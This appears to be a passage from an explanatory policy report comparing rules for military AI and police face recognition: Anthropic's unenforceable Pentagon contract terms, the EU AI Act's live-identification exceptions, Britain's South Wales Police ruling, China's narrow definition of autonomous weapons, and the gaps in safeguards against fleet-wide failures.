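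Contract limits are also hard to enforce. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. The government version recorded risk scores for users' requests, but the company could not read them. If Claude had made the same mistake in ten military offices, Anthropic might not have known unless someone reported it.

### Limits on police cameras in Europe and Britain

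The European Union's AI Act (2024) does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It does cover police systems, and a military system comes under the Act if police start using it for ordinary law enforcement, for example by running a camera network on army software.

The Act generally bans police from identifying people live in public places by their faces or other physical features. A member state can allow exceptions for three purposes:

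- to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack
- to find suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Police need approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency, they can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. They may search only for specific people, within limits on time and place, and may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match. A London-style deployment would probably not qualify unless the police greatly narrowed the watchlist.

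These limits reduce the number of people an error can harm but do not make each alarm more reliable. If police used cameras that wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of people to look for one suspect among 20,000 railway passengers, they would still get about 20 false alarms and at most one correct one.

The Act is less strict about searching recorded images after a crime, though these searches can also lead to wrongful arrests. Police can generally search without special approval to identify a suspect for the first time if they have objective facts linked to the offence.

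Britain, which is outside the EU, has relied on general police powers, data protection law and human rights law to govern police face recognition. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over who went on the watchlist and where the cameras went. The government began consulting on a dedicated law in December 2025. A clear national rule could stop one force's bad practice from spreading to others, but a badly chosen rule would affect all 43 forces in England and Wales at once, as the lower match threshold did.

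### China's stated policy and its practice

China says it supports banning some autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. Its 2022 working paper for the CCW talks lists five characteristics of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout the mission, cannot be stopped once they start, kill indiscriminately, and learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, a fleet of 10,000 drones that hunt people would be allowed as long as someone could switch them off.

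China's policy gives designers a reason to include an off switch and to avoid systems that learn after deployment. But China has not published a detailed counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders cannot tell how its forces test their weapons or check updates. China's plans to automate more of its armed forces are compatible with its stated policy, because the policy's definition would exclude most weapons that other countries are building.

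China's Personal Information Protection Law (2021) allows cameras that identify people in public places only when public security requires them, and it requires signs. Rules that took effect in June 2025 also bar organisations from making face recognition the only way to verify identity if another method would work. These rules may restrain shops and landlords more than the police, who can more easily claim a public security purpose. The platform in Xinjiang shows how broadly officials have interpreted that purpose. The leaked bulletin on its mass detentions dates from 2017, so it can't show whether the later law has changed anything.

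### Which rules would stop a failure from spreading

Many of these rules are meant to make a single weapon or camera system lawful and reliable. The table shows how far the public American and European rules would also limit a failure across a fleet or a country. Some European rules for high-risk systems, which include police face recognition, have not yet taken effect.

| Safeguard | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | EU AI Act, for police face recognition |
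|---|---|---|
| Testing after updates | Required, with a focus on safety features | New assessment after a substantial change |
| Staged release | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Incident reporting | Left to ordinary accident investigations | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
| Off switch | Operators need clear steps to deactivate functions | The person supervising must be able to stop the system |
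| Review of the whole fleet | No specific rule | No specific rule |

Testing after updates is the most valuable safeguard already in force for American weapons, because an update can give every copy of a weapon the same new flaw in a day. The testing rule would help more if it clearly covered data files, like the one that caused CrowdStrike's outage, as well as programs.

Staged release would have few drawbacks in peacetime. A military could require it for routine updates and let a senior commander skip it when an enemy is exploiting a known weakness. The Pentagon's directive, by contrast, requires weapons that developers can reprogram rapidly. Speed helps when repairing a fault, but a mistaken repair would also spread quickly, as one did at Knight Capital.

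The largest gap is the lack of a fleet-level review. Officials approve a type of weapon, and an increase in numbers does not trigger a second review. The Pentagon could therefore approve a drone when it planned to buy 50 and later operate 50,000 without returning to the same officials. In a fleet-level review, officials could check how many weapons share a model or supplier, what would make them fail together, and whether someone could ground them all within minutes. They could also limit how many weapons run each software version.

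Incident reporting helps only if the report reaches other users of the same software. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. A supplier can compare failures across many customers, which a single unit can't do, but it needs the military to report them. Secrecy is an obstacle, since a list of failures would help an enemy. A classified database shared between the armed services and cleared suppliers would reduce that danger while still letting the people who could fix the failures see them.

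Governments come closer to agreeing on off switches than on any other safeguard. China calls weapons that nobody can stop unacceptable, and the Pentagon requires procedures for deactivation. Neither policy ensures that a switch works when the enemy jams the radio link, or that a single intrusion cannot disable both the switch and the weapons. Requiring tests of the switch under jamming and on many weapons at once would be more useful than a general promise of human control.

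Another gap in Directive 3000.09 is that it covers weapons, so software that only proposes targets can fall outside its senior review even when thousands of strikes depend on it. The outdated record that led to the strike on the school in Minab could have misled a crew even if its weapons met every requirement in the directive. In the letter, Gallego asked how the revised version would prevent harm from such software as well as from weapons.
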